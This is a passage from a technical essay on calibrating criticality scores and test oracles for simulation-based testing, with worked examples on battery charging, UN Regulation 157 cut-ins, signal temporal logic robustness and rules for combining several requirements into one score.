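*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, by Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), shows that such cut-offs can be far from meeting the coincidence condition. The researchers tested whether common metrics pick out the objects that are critical for the car, using simulated accident scenarios with about 5.5 million labelled objects. With time-to-collision, 99% of the flagged objects were critical, but the metric found only 8% of all critical objects and 3% of the critical pedestrians. Time-to-accident, a related metric, found 97% of the critical objects,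 but only 8% of the objects it flagged were critical.

These figures should be read with caution because Gamerdinger and colleagues built part of their labels from time-to-collision itself, with a cut-off of 3 seconds, which favours that metric's precision. Their labels also mark objects that the car needs to perceive, a broader category than violated requirements. Zhang and colleagues likewise call a scenario critical if it causes a potential risk of harm, which includes a near miss in which the system met every requirement. Flagging that near miss is correct if the aim is to find critical scenarios, but it is a false alarm if the aim is to find violations.

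The threshold can also be learned from labelled examples. Gamerdinger and colleagues trained several classifiers and set each one's threshold to the value that best balanced misses and false alarms. The best classifier found 94% of the critical objects, and 93% of the objects it flagged were critical. These figures are probably too favourable, because they chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure the results. Any errors in the labels also affect a learned threshold. Where a requirement states a limit, the calibration rule can set the threshold without labelled examples.

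A cut-off on time-to-collision can come from a requirement too. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems, and covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. When a slower car cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision if

time-to-collision > v/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

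where v is the speed at which the gap closes. The formula follows from a simple braking calculation. The car covers v · 0.35 s of the gap before it brakes fully and another v²/(2 · 6 m/s²) while it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Dividing the sum by v turns this distance into a time.

The resulting limit is 0.77 seconds at a closing speed of 5 metres per second and 2.43 seconds at 25 metres per second. A fixed cut-off of 2 seconds would misclassify some cut-ins at both speeds. At 5 metres per second, it would treat a collision after a cut-in at 1.5 seconds as unpreventable, although the car has almost twice the distance it needs. At 25 metres per second, it would treat a collision after a cut-in at 2.2 seconds as preventable, although the car cannot slow down in time to avoid it.

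This limit determines which cut-ins the system has to handle, and the system violates the requirement if it collides after one of them. The smallest time-to-collision in a run is not enough to identify a violation, because it falls to zero in every collision, including the unpreventable ones. To satisfy the coincidence condition, κ would have to depend on both the outcome and the conditions at the moment of the cut-in.

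A threshold that matches a requirement perfectly can still miss avoidable collisions if the requirement is too lenient. Mattas and colleagues tested the regulation's formula on 99 severe cut-ins from German motorways, in all of which the human drivers had avoided a collision. A simulated car that followed the formula crashed in 14 of them, so the formula would class these as unpreventable. In those 14 cases, the human drivers had anticipated the cut-in and slowed down early, never braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. An automated car could collide in such a situation without violating the requirement, so a perfectly calibrated κ would stay below its threshold.

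### Bounded scores around UN Regulation 157

To represent early braking, Mattas and colleagues proposed a driver model for the regulation. It uses two *fuzzy* scores, which express danger as a degree between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The proactive score (PFS) reflects whether the car could still stop in time if the vehicle in front braked hard. The critical score (CFS) measures imminent danger and is zero unless the car is faster than the vehicle in front.

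The proactive score is built like a component score, except that its floor value and fatal value change with speed:

d_safe = v·τ + v²/(2·b_comf) − v_front²/(2·b_front) + 2 m

d_unsafe = v·τ + v²/(2·b_max) − v_front²/(2·b_front)

Here v is the car's speed, v_front the speed of the vehicle in front, and τ a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The car can brake comfortably at b_comf = 3 m/s² and at most at b_max = 6 m/s², while the vehicle in front can brake at b_front = 7 m/s². The score is 0 if the gap minus a 2-metre margin is above d_safe, 1 if it is below d_unsafe, and linear in between. If both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, the score is 0 at gaps above 82 metres, 0.60 at a gap of 50 metres, and 1 at gaps below 28 metres.

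Several cut-offs for these scores exist, but none marks a violation:

- *Action.* As *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) describes, the model driver brakes gently as soon as the proactive score is above 0, and harder once the critical score is above 0.
- *Difficulty of a cut-in.* Mattas and colleagues call a preventable cut-in difficult if the critical score exceeds 0.9. Otherwise it is easy if the proactive score stays below 0.85, and medium if not.
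- *Difficulty of a cut-out*, in which the car in front leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. Here the critical score becomes large in almost every run, so they measure both scores at the moment the driver notices the danger. The case is easy if both are 0, and difficult if the critical score is above 0.5.

The different cut-offs for cut-ins and cut-outs show that even a bounded, physically motivated score has no single threshold that works for every scenario. A threshold of zero would be particularly poor at identifying violations, because when Mattas and colleagues ran the model on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes, it braked in 15,782 of them (6.5%), though mostly gently.

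The top of the scale has a clearer meaning. According to Donà and colleagues, a proactive score of 1 means that braking at 6 metres per second squared would not be enough if the vehicle in front braked hard. A user could make that a requirement, but the threshold would then be 1, and violations could not be graded. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the critical score's two distances coincide when the car would already be slower than the vehicle ahead after the reaction time. The score then jumps from 0 to 1, so every threshold between those values gives the same result.

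The regulation separates a scenario's difficulty from the pass or fail verdict. In the text published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, the pass and fail criteria for track tests come "solely from the technical requirements". The approval authority classifies the difficulty of the scenarios separately, so that it can include difficult tests and even some in which a collision is unavoidable. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) later tested the fuzzy model on real cut-in manoeuvres and found it effective for sorting preventable cases by difficulty.

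### Letting a separate oracle give the verdict

Testers can make the same separation in simulation. The criticality function guides the search, and an independent test oracle compares the measurements with the limits. A battery at 50.6 °C would pass regardless of its criticality score, and so would a charge of exactly 7.2 hours.

A testing setup with a component called an "oracle" may still lack this independence. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* defines a search-based testing problem by the system, the search domain, a fitness function and an oracle, but the oracle receives only the fitness values. In its lane-keeping example, the fitness is the car's largest distance from the centre line, and the oracle fails a run if that distance is above a threshold. An error in the fitness function therefore directly affects the verdict, as in the battery study.

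Separating the score from the oracle is especially useful when the score does more than measure violations. Hauer and colleagues search for runs in which the car changes lanes and comes too close to another vehicle. Their search minimises a fitness value. To steer it towards lane changes, they give every run without one a higher value than any run with one, graded by how far the run was from producing the manoeuvre. But a car that breaks the safety distance without changing lanes also gets a high value, so a threshold on the fitness value would record a pass. An oracle that checks the distance directly would catch the violation.

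Calibration still matters with a separate oracle. The oracle removes false alarms from the list of failures, but it can only judge simulated runs. If κ is low in a region where the system fails, the search may never go there. Some methods also use the threshold during the search. For example, a method that estimates the probability of failure through a series of rising score levels has to end with the oracle's set of failures. If its last level is instead κ ≥ c with a wrong c, it estimates the probability of a different event.

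Keeping both takes little extra work, since the oracle uses measurements that the monitor already takes. Testers can then compare the two verdicts on every run. They can also check the formulas before the first simulation by entering values just below, at and just above each limit. For the battery, entering 50.5 °C would have revealed the error.

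## Turning a whole simulation run into one number

A simulated charge can last nine hours, and the simulated components exchange data once per second, so the monitor may record 32,400 battery temperatures in a single run. To reduce these to one component score, Grujic and colleagues report the highest score that occurs during the run, which for temperature is the score at the hottest moment. For charging time, the highest score is always the final one, because elapsed time only increases.

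### What the worst moment leaves out

This *worst-moment rule* suits requirements that apply at every moment. The battery must not exceed 51 °C, so a single reading of 52 °C is a violation whatever happens in the rest of the run, and taking the highest reading will always catch it. But the resulting score does not reflect how long a violation lasts, how often it recurs or whether the system recovers. Three invented runs, scored with the recalibrated temperature formula that covers −5 °C to 65 °C, show the effect.

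| Run | Time above the limit | Worst-moment score | Excess multiplied by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 minute at 58 °C | 0.90 | 7 degree-minutes |
| E | 2 hours at 52 °C | 0.81 | 120 degree-minutes |
| F | 1 minute at 58 °C, ten times | 0.90 | 70 degree-minutes |

The worst-moment rule ranks the brief, large violation in run D as worse than the long, small one in run E. Multiplying the excess by its duration reverses the order. The right ranking depends on the kind of damage. Grujic and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding high temperatures, faster ageing and defects in the cells. Run D is worse if a defect sets in at a particular temperature, but run E is worse if ageing builds up with the time spent hot. Run F is worse than run D in both cases, but the worst-moment rule gives them the same score.

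Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe an automated car that has to leave its lane to get past a broken-down vehicle. Two possible paths stray equally far from the lane, but only one returns to it. A measure of the deviation at its worst moment gives both paths the same score. Their measure adds a term for how long the deviation still has to last, with a weight that the user chooses. A larger weight favours paths that return sooner over paths that stray less far.

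When a requirement limits duration, the worst-moment rule gets verdicts wrong as well as rankings. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting small generators to the electricity grid. A generator may push the voltage above 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, and must never push it above twice that peak. The paper's rule for such limits amounts to setting aside the worst readings, up to the permitted duration, and taking the worst reading that remains. If the battery were allowed 30 minutes above 51 °C per charge, runs D and F would pass and run E would fail by one degree.

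### Signal temporal logic

Many requirements are more complicated than a fixed limit. For example, a battery may be allowed to get hot if it cools down soon afterwards. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, is a formal language for such requirements. Its formulas describe *signals*, which are quantities recorded over time, such as the battery temperature T. The simplest formula compares a signal with a constant, as in T < 51. "Not", "and" and "or" work as in ordinary logic, and further operators refer to time. "Always[0, 30] φ" means that the formula φ holds at every moment from now until 30 minutes from now. "Eventually[0, 30] φ" means that φ holds at at least one of those moments. Time operators can be nested, in which case the inner interval is measured from each moment in the outer one.

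The robustness of a formula is a signed number, which testers calculate from the innermost parts outwards:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| always[a, b] φ | the smallest value of φ between a and b |
| eventually[a, b] φ | the largest value of φ between a and b |

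"And" takes the smaller value because it fails if any part fails, and "or" takes the larger because one true part is enough. "Always" is an "and" over all moments, so it follows the worst-moment rule. "Eventually" is an "or" over all moments, so it takes the value at the best moment. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), this definition of robustness is the most common in testing and monitoring, though there are others.

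The robustness of "always T < 51" is 51 minus the peak temperature, so it is −7 in run D. This is the requirement margin at the worst moment, and the calibration rule can turn it into a component score.

### A formula worked by hand

Suppose that whenever the battery is hotter than 48 °C during the first 40 minutes, it has to cool below 45 °C within 20 minutes. Most requirements in industry have this form, in which a trigger calls for a response, as Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) note in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*. "If A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the formula is

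always[0, 40] ( not (T > 48) or eventually[0, 20] (T < 45) )

With one temperature reading every ten minutes, the calculation goes as follows:

| Minute | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature T | 44 | 47 | 50 | 49 | 46 | 43 | 42 |
| not (T > 48), which is 48 − T | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | | |
| T < 45, which is 45 − T | 1 | −2 | −5 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| eventually[0, 20] (T < 45) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | | |
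| the two joined by "or" | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | | |

Each entry in the "eventually" row is the largest of the current value and the next two in the row above. At minute 20 these are −5, −4 and −1, so the entry is −1. Each entry in the "or" row is the larger of that minute's values in the second and fourth rows of numbers. "Always" takes the smallest value in the last row, so the robustness of the run is −1. The violation starts at minute 20, when the battery is at 50 °C. Twenty minutes later it has cooled only to 46 °C, one degree too hot to meet the requirement.

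Both parts of this formula are in degrees. When a formula mixes units, the "or" and "and" rules compare numbers with no common scale. This problem falls under combining several requirements.

### What the sign guarantees

If the robustness is above zero, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is below zero, the run violates it. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a more expressive logic with the same kind of rules. The theorem does not cover a robustness of exactly zero, because zero does not determine whether the formula is true. For example, T < 51 and T ≤ 51 both have the robustness 51 − T. At exactly 51 °C, both get the value 0, but the first is false and the second is true.

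Chen and colleagues state a stronger result, that the robustness is positive exactly when the formula holds. This is false at the boundary, because their basic comparison is "greater than or equal to", which holds when the two sides are equal and the robustness is 0. Testers who need a verdict at the boundary, as for a charge of exactly 7.2 hours, have to check whether the formula is true as well as compute its robustness.

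### Adding up instead of taking the worst

Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, criticise the worst-moment rule because a change at any moment other than the worst doesn't affect the robustness. A search may therefore not detect that one test is closer to failure than another. They use *valued Booleans*, introduced in earlier work, which give each formula a truth value and a separate, non-negative robustness, so "true with robustness 0" differs from "false with robustness 0". The truth value follows ordinary logic, and testers can choose how to calculate the robustness without affecting the truth value.

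Their alternative is an additive rule. For "φ and ψ", with robustness x and y, it works as follows:

- If both are false, the result is false with robustness x + y.
- If only one is false, the result is false with the robustness of that one.
- If both are true, the result is true with robustness 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel.

"Always" applies this rule to all moments and corrects for the length of the time step. In a run that violates "always T ≤ 51", the result is the excess summed over the time the battery spends above the limit. That is 7 degree-minutes for run D and 120 for run E (last column of the first table). The worst-moment rule and the additive rule therefore rank the two runs differently.

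For runs that pass, the additive robustness is 1 divided by the sum of (time step / margin) over all moments. Small margins contribute most to this sum, but large ones still affect it. Eddeland and colleagues draw four traces to show when each rule ranks runs well. The one-hour runs below reproduce the pattern with invented numbers.

| Run | Margin for most of the hour | Margin in the dips | Worst-moment robustness | Additive robustness |
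|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dip | 3° for 50 min | 1° for 10 min | 1 | 0.0375 |
| Two dips | 3° for 40 min | 1° for 20 min in all | 1 | 0.0300 |
| Deep dip, very safe otherwise | 10° for 50 min | 0.5° for 10 min | 0.5 | 0.0400 |
| Deep dip, fairly safe otherwise | 4° for 50 min | 0.5° for 10 min | 0.5 | 0.0308 |

The run with two dips comes close to failure twice, and only the additive rule ranks it more dangerous than the run with one. In the third run the battery gets within half a degree of the limit, but the additive rule ranks this run the safest of the four because the large margin in the other 50 minutes outweighs the dip. The worst-moment rule ranks it correctly. In the fourth run the margin outside the dip is smaller, and both rules rank the run more dangerous than the first.

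Joining a requirement to itself with "and" should change nothing, but the additive rule also halves the robustness if the requirement holds and doubles it if the requirement fails. A requirement that appears twice in a specification therefore counts for more. Eddeland and colleagues know of no rule that avoids this, is sensitive to every part of a formula, and gives the same result however the parts are ordered and grouped. They conjecture that none exists. The additive total also grows with the length of the violation, so a user who wants a bounded criticality function needs to set a fatal value in degree-minutes and a cap.

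In their experiments, neither rule was better overall. They searched for violations in four simulated systems, with up to 1,000 iterations per attempt, and compared both rules with a baseline that used only pass or fail. On a model of an automatic gearbox, the additive rule did clearly better for four of the eight requirements and the worst-moment rule for two. The worst-moment rule also did better for two requirements on a fuel controller. The baseline did better than both rules on a small artificial system, which they had designed so that the margin grows as the inputs approach the failing region. A tester who knows little about the system has no good way to choose a rule in advance.

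Averaging over time also takes every moment into account, but violations and compliant stretches can cancel out. A battery that spends an hour 5 degrees above its limit and another hour 5 degrees below it has an average margin of zero. Akazaki and Hasuo, who added averaging operators to STL in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015), therefore calculate positive and negative robustness separately. Halder and colleagues object that averaging rules also average across the parts of a formula. In their example, one part of an "and" fails by 100, the other holds by 0.1, and the result is about −50. Their measure accounts for duration only within each comparison and uses the usual minimum and maximum everywhere else, so the result stays at −100.

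### Runs in which the tested situation never arises

Suppose the battery in the cooling example never gets hotter than 30 °C. "Not (T > 48)" then has a robustness of at least 18 at every moment, and so does the whole formula. The run passes by a wide margin, but it gives no evidence about whether the battery cools down in time, because the battery never got hot.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls such a run vacuous and detects it with a second formula, which holds if the trigger never occurs. For the battery, this formula is "always[0, 40] not (T > 48)". Testers can check the formula after each run and count the vacuous passes separately. If 9,900 out of 10,000 passing runs are vacuous, only 100 have tested the cooling.

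The robustness of a vacuous run can still guide a search, because it falls from 18 towards 0 as the battery warms to 48 °C. Eddeland and colleagues strengthen this effect by multiplying the robustness of the condition by a constant, which steers the search towards triggering the condition before breaking the response. This works only if the trigger is a matter of degree. A lane change is a yes-or-no event, and a formula that treats it as one gives the search no measure of how close the car came to changing lanes.

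Hauer and colleagues deal with such events in their motorway scenario. The car under test accelerates from standstill, catches up with a slower car and moves into the middle lane behind a second car. At the same moment, a third car moves into the middle lane behind the car under test. The test space has ten parameters: the starting position, starting time and target speed of each of the other three cars, and the time at which the third car changes lanes. In most of this space, the intended situation doesn't occur. The car under test may stay in its lane or pull out in front of the second car, or the third car may change lanes several seconds too late. Testers cannot exclude these points beforehand, because the car under test decides for itself when to change lanes.

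The solution is a set of templates, each of which returns 0 if a condition is met and otherwise measures how far the run was from meeting it:

- *Positioning.* If one car should be behind another at a given moment but is in front, the value is the distance between them. If a car should be in a gap between two others but is outside it, the value is its distance from the middle of the gap.
- *Timing.* If an event should fall within a time window but doesn't, the value is its distance in seconds from the middle of the window. For the two lane changes, the window opens one second before the car under test crosses the lane marking and closes when it is fully in the new lane. The value compares the middle of this window with the middle of the third car's lane change.

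They then nest the templates. The function checks the conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that fails determines the value, plus an offset larger than anything the later levels can produce. Only if all conditions hold does the function return the smallest margin over the safety distance during the lane change. Lower values are better for the search. With the offsets of Hauer and colleagues, which are powers of ten, some invented runs would get these values:

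| What happens in the run | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The car under test stays in its lane | constant | infinite |
| It changes lanes 40 m in front of the second car | 100,000 + 40 | 100,040 |
| The third car changes lanes 25 m in front of it | 10,000 + 25 | 10,025 |
| It changes lanes from second 7 to 10, the third car from 13 to 16 | 1,000 + (14.5 − 8) | 1,006.5 |
| All conditions hold, with 4 m to spare | 4 | 4 |
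| All conditions hold, but it is 3 m too close | −3 | −3 |

The search can therefore first get the cars into position, then match the lane changes in time, and finally reduce the margin. The outermost level is a constant, so it doesn't guide the search, but Hauer and colleagues accept this because many points in the test space already lead to a lane change. If lane changes were rare, that level would need a graded measure too.

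These values are unbounded and decrease as criticality increases. To fit them into a κ between 0 and 1, a user could reserve the range from 0 to 0.4 for runs where a condition fails, with a band for each level, and scale the safety margin between 0.4 and 1. A score of 0.35 would then mean the run hadn't tested the requirement, so testers should not report it as a safe pass.

Hauer and colleagues wrote functions of this kind for all 24 types of motorway scenario that earlier researchers had extracted from recordings of collisions and near-collisions. Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner later adapted the templates to junctions in *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems in Intersection Scenarios* (2021).

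### Runs that never finish

A battery that keeps overheating may pause repeatedly and never reach 95% charge. Grujic and colleagues stop such runs at nine hours, which does not affect the score because it has already reached its maximum by then. Stopping at the 7.2-hour limit would have given all late charges the same score. Stopping at six hours would have been worse, because the monitor could not have distinguished a charge that needed another half hour, which is allowed, from one that needed another three.

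STL can also score the same deadline. The formula "Eventually[0, 7.2 h] (charge ≥ 95%)" has a robustness value in every run that lasts at least 7.2 hours, even if the battery never reaches 95%. This value is in percentage points of charge, and it can rank late runs differently from the charging time. Suppose one battery is at 94% after 7.2 hours but then pauses to cool and reaches 95% after 8.3 hours, while another is at 88% after 7.2 hours and reaches 95% after 7.7 hours. The first misses the required charge by 1 percentage point, compared with 7 for the second, but it finishes 1.1 hours late, compared with half an hour for the second.

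If a run stops early, testers can also calculate the range of robustness values it could still have reached. Chen and colleagues build on an existing method that does this while a run is in progress. If the battery reaches 55 °C in the second hour, the robustness of "always T ≤ 51" can be at most −4 whatever happens next, so the run has certainly failed, although its score may still get worse. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the run is undecided, and any single score for it is chosen by convention.

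The maximum score makes sense for the battery because failing to finish in nine hours is itself a violation. But an automated car that waits at a junction until the simulation ends may have kept every safety distance, and a simulator crash halfway through a run is not evidence against the car. Giving such runs a score of 1 would cause false alarms, so the monitor has to record why a run ended as well as when.

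## Combining several requirements in one score

The battery has two requirements, and an automated car has many more. An aggregation rule combines a run's component scores, one for each requirement, into the single value κ(x). The usual choices are the maximum and the weighted sum. Of the two, only the maximum guarantees that a threshold on κ still marks violations, but it discards information that a search could use.

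### Why the maximum preserves the verdicts

Let s₁(x), …, sₙ(x) be the component scores of a run. Suppose that each of them meets the coincidence condition at the same threshold c, so that sᵢ(x) ≥ c exactly when the run violates requirement i. If κ(x) is the largest of these scores, it meets the condition too:

- No missed violation: if the run violates requirement j, then sⱼ(x) ≥ c. The maximum is at least as large as sⱼ(x), so κ(x) ≥ c.
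- No false alarm: if κ(x) ≥ c, then some component score sⱼ(x) equals κ(x) and is at least c. The run therefore violates requirement j.

The proof holds for any number of requirements and any shape of component score, provided that all components share the same threshold. Errors in a component, such as the false alarms of the published temperature score, carry over to κ.

Some testers look for runs that break several requirements at once, which is how Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) define a critical scenario in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*. The minimum of the component scores suits this aim because it reaches the threshold c exactly when all of them do.

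### Why a weighted sum cannot

A weighted sum has the form κ = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Two invented battery runs, scored with the recalibrated formulas, show the problem with equal weights:

| Run | Charging time | Highest temperature | Component scores | Maximum | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (violates the time limit) | 9 h | 23 °C | 1.0 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
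| H (meets both limits) | 6.75 h | 47.5 °C | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

No threshold separates run G, which took nine hours, from run H, which is compliant. A threshold of 0.70 or lower flags H, and any higher threshold misses G.

Changing the weights does not help if every pair of scores between 0 and 1 can occur. Suppose the time score has weight w and the temperature score has weight 1 − w. Both limits correspond to a score of 0.8, and the user may choose any threshold t for the weighted sum.

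1. A run that scores 0.79 on both requirements is compliant, and its weighted sum is 0.79 whatever the weights are. To avoid a false alarm, t must be above 0.79. The same holds for 0.799, 0.7999 and so on, so t must be at least 0.8.
2. A run that scores 0.8 for time and 0 for temperature counts as a violation. Its sum is 0.8w, which reaches t only if w = 1.
3. A run that scores 0 for time and 0.8 for temperature also counts as a violation. Its sum is 0.8(1 − w), which reaches t only if w = 0.

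No weight meets both demands. The problem also affects runs that aren't borderline. To catch a run with scores of 1 and 0, w must be at least 0.8, but to catch one with scores of 0 and 1, w must be at most 0.2. Some runs with a fatal value will therefore pass. The argument works for any c between 0 and 1 and extends to more than two requirements.

Plotting one score on each axis shows why. The compliant runs fill a square whose outer corner is at (0.8, 0.8), and the violations fill the L-shaped region around it. A threshold on a weighted sum is a straight line, so it cannot follow the square's corner. If all pairs of scores were equally common, equal weights with a threshold of 0.8 would cause no false alarms but miss 78% of the violations. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch every violation but also flag half of the compliant runs.

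Real systems do not produce every pair, and a straight line might happen to separate the pairs that do occur. But the testers would have to know this before running any simulations. It is also unlikely in the battery system, because a very low current charges the battery too slowly and hardly heats it. Runs like G are therefore a normal way for this system to fail.

### What weights are good for

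Grujic and colleagues call the choice of aggregation rule a crucial modelling decision. They considered a weighted sum because it would reflect both charging time and temperature. Besides the risk of dilution, their practical objection was that nobody had specified how important each requirement was.

There is still a case for weights. The maximum gives a run with scores of 0.9 and 0.9 the same κ as one with 0.9 and 0.2, although the first breaks two requirements and the second only one. It also has no place for the judgement that an overheated battery matters more than a late one. A user who wants this information without losing the verdicts can apply the weights only above the threshold:

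κ = max{s₁, …, sₙ} if every score is below c

κ = c + w₁·max{s₁ − c, 0} + … + wₙ·max{sₙ − c, 0} otherwise

The weights must be positive and add up to 1. A compliant run keeps its maximum as its score, which is below c. A violating run scores at least c, because none of the added terms is negative, and at most 1. With c = 0.8 and equal weights, the run with two violations scores 0.9 and the run with one scores 0.85. The drawback is that a single fatal value no longer brings κ to 1. If everything else is compliant, the run scores 0.9.

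Weights are also exchange rates between units, and it is easy to set one without noticing. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested whether Apollo, Baidu's automated driving platform, brakes for a pedestrian who crosses the road. Their search minimised this objective:

summed distance − journey distance − 1000 × number of accidents

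The summed distance is the sum of the car's distances, in metres, to every other road user at every time step. The journey distance is the straight-line distance between the car's first and last positions. Ebadi and colleagues merged the three quantities because they saw no conflict between them, and they gave accidents a large factor because they were looking for crashes.

Whether 1000 is large enough depends on how many time steps the simulator records. Two invented runs each have one pedestrian. In the first, the car travels 60 metres, is 25 metres from the pedestrian on average, and hits them. In the second, it travels 40 metres, stops properly and waits nearby, so the average distance is 14 metres.

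| Time steps per run | Run with a crash | Run without a crash | Run that the search prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 − 60 − 1000 = −810 | 140 − 40 = 100 | crash |
| 100 | 2500 − 60 − 1000 = 1440 | 1400 − 40 = 1360 | no crash |

Recording ten times as often reverses the order, even though the cars behave the same. Every crash is certain to outrank every safe run only if the factor exceeds the largest difference the other terms can produce. Hauer and colleagues chose the offsets in their lane-change function this way.

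The objective was still useful for guiding the search. With the same number of simulations, the search by Ebadi and colleagues found twice as many collisions as random testing. The factor of 1000 did not affect the verdicts, because a collision counted as a failure regardless of its total score.

### Masking

The maximum depends only on the highest component score, so that component can hide changes in all the others, an effect called masking. Suppose a charge takes 6.3 hours, which scores 0.7. A peak battery temperature of 44 °C also scores 0.7, and lower peaks score less, so κ is 0.7 whether the battery peaks at 25 °C or 43 °C. The verdict is correct in both cases, but a search that varies the ambient temperature can't tell from κ that the 43 °C run is much closer to overheating.

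One violation can also mask another. A run with scores of 0.95 and 0.85 has the same maximum as one with 0.95 and 0.3, so engineers who look only at κ may fix one defect and not learn of the other until the next round of tests. They can avoid this by storing the component scores along with κ.

Robustness in temporal logic has the same weakness in a stronger form. For "φ and ψ" it takes the smaller of two margins, just as κ takes the larger of two scores, but the margins keep their physical units. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini call this the scale problem. One of their examples requires a car to go faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The margin for engine speed can be in the thousands, while the margin for the car's speed is in the tens. Stating the engine speed in revolutions per hour would raise the limit to 240,000 and make the imbalance sixty times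 larger.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a model of an automatic gearbox. The search controls the throttle and brake over 30 seconds. The requirement, AT5_5, is that the car's speed stays below 134 and its engine speed below 4,780. They multiplied both the speed output and its limit of 134 by 0.01, 1, 10 or 1000, so the same inputs violate the requirement in all four versions. They ran Breach, an established falsification tool, 30 times on each version with different random seeds. They also ran their own method, which uses a bandit algorithm.

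The two margin columns in the table below are for one invented run, in which the car reaches a speed of 120 and an engine speed of 4,700. The last two columns give the measured results.

| Factor applied to speed | Speed margin | Engine-speed margin | Margin that sets the robustness | Successes with Breach | Successes with the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 80 | speed | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
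| 1 | 14 | 80 | speed | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| 10 | 140 | 80 | engine speed | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| 1000 | 14,000 | 80 | engine speed | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Breach went from always succeeding to always failing because of a change of units. The effect was smaller for other requirements. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled two more groups of five requirements each, Breach's average number of successes ranged from 15.4 to 30 in one group and from 4.8 to 16.6 in the other.

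### Why comparable scales made matters worse

Bringing both quantities to a similar scale does not necessarily solve the problem. Multiplying the speed by 10 does this roughly, since a limit of 1,340 is of the same order as one of 4,780, but this is one of the versions in which Breach failed every time. For requirements of this kind with speed limits from 130 to 137, Zhang and colleagues report that the average fell from 14.1 successes out of 30 to 0.4 after rescaling. The first average includes all eight speed limits, but the second includes only the five that they rescaled. Those five averaged 11.2 before the change, so the like-for-like drop is from 11.2 to 0.4, slightly smaller than the published figures suggest.

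The researchers found the cause by monitoring one of the searches. After the rescaling, the engine-speed margin was often the smaller one, so Breach searched for a way to push the engine speed above 4,780. That is impossible in this model, because the engine speed comes close to its limit but never crosses it. The car's speed can cross its own limit. The factor of 0.01 worked well because it made the car-speed margin tiny, which concentrated the search on the requirement that the car could break.

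The best scale therefore depends on where the system is weak, which is what the testers are trying to find out. Even perfect calibration doesn't solve this problem, because it puts the components' limits at the same height on the scale without showing which limits the system can cross. If one component reaches 0.78 in most runs but can never reach 0.8, it hides every change in the other components below 0.78.

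### Choosing one requirement at a time

Zhang and colleagues restored the success rate by keeping the margins separate. Violating either part of an "and" requirement violates the whole requirement, so their method picks one part, searches for a violation of that part alone for a while, and then picks again. Choosing which part to search is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must divide the available plays between machines that have paid well and machines that might turn out to be better.

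The payout in this case is the progress that the search has made on a requirement:

gain = (largest margin so far − latest margin) / largest margin so far

If the speed margin has shrunk from 60 to 15, the gain is 45/60 = 0.75. Multiplying the speed by 10 turns the margins into 600 and 150, and the gain is still 0.75. Because the unit cancels, the method is almost unaffected by scale, as the last column of the table shows.

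A high gain can be misleading if the engine speed comes close to a limit it cannot break. The more successful of the two versions tested therefore adds a bonus to requirements it has chosen less often, so that it keeps returning to them. Over the five requirements rescaled by a factor of 10, this version averaged 27.6 successes, compared with 0.4 for Breach. Without artificial rescaling, it also raised the average for all eight speed limits from 14.1 to 28.2.

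An "or" requirement needs more care because the system violates it only by breaking both parts at the same moment. When the method works on one part, it evaluates that part only at moments when the run violates the other. This fails if such moments are hard to produce. The method also handles only two parts at a time, and Zhang and colleagues left requirements with more parts to later work.

### Scaling by effective range

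*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) proposes a method for scaling robustness values to between 0 and 1, the range needed to train its neural networks. The example requirement is that either a car's speed stays below 50 for the first 10 time units or its engine speed exceeds 2,700 at some point in the first 30. The car's speed can range from 0 to 120 and the engine speed from 0 to 4,800.

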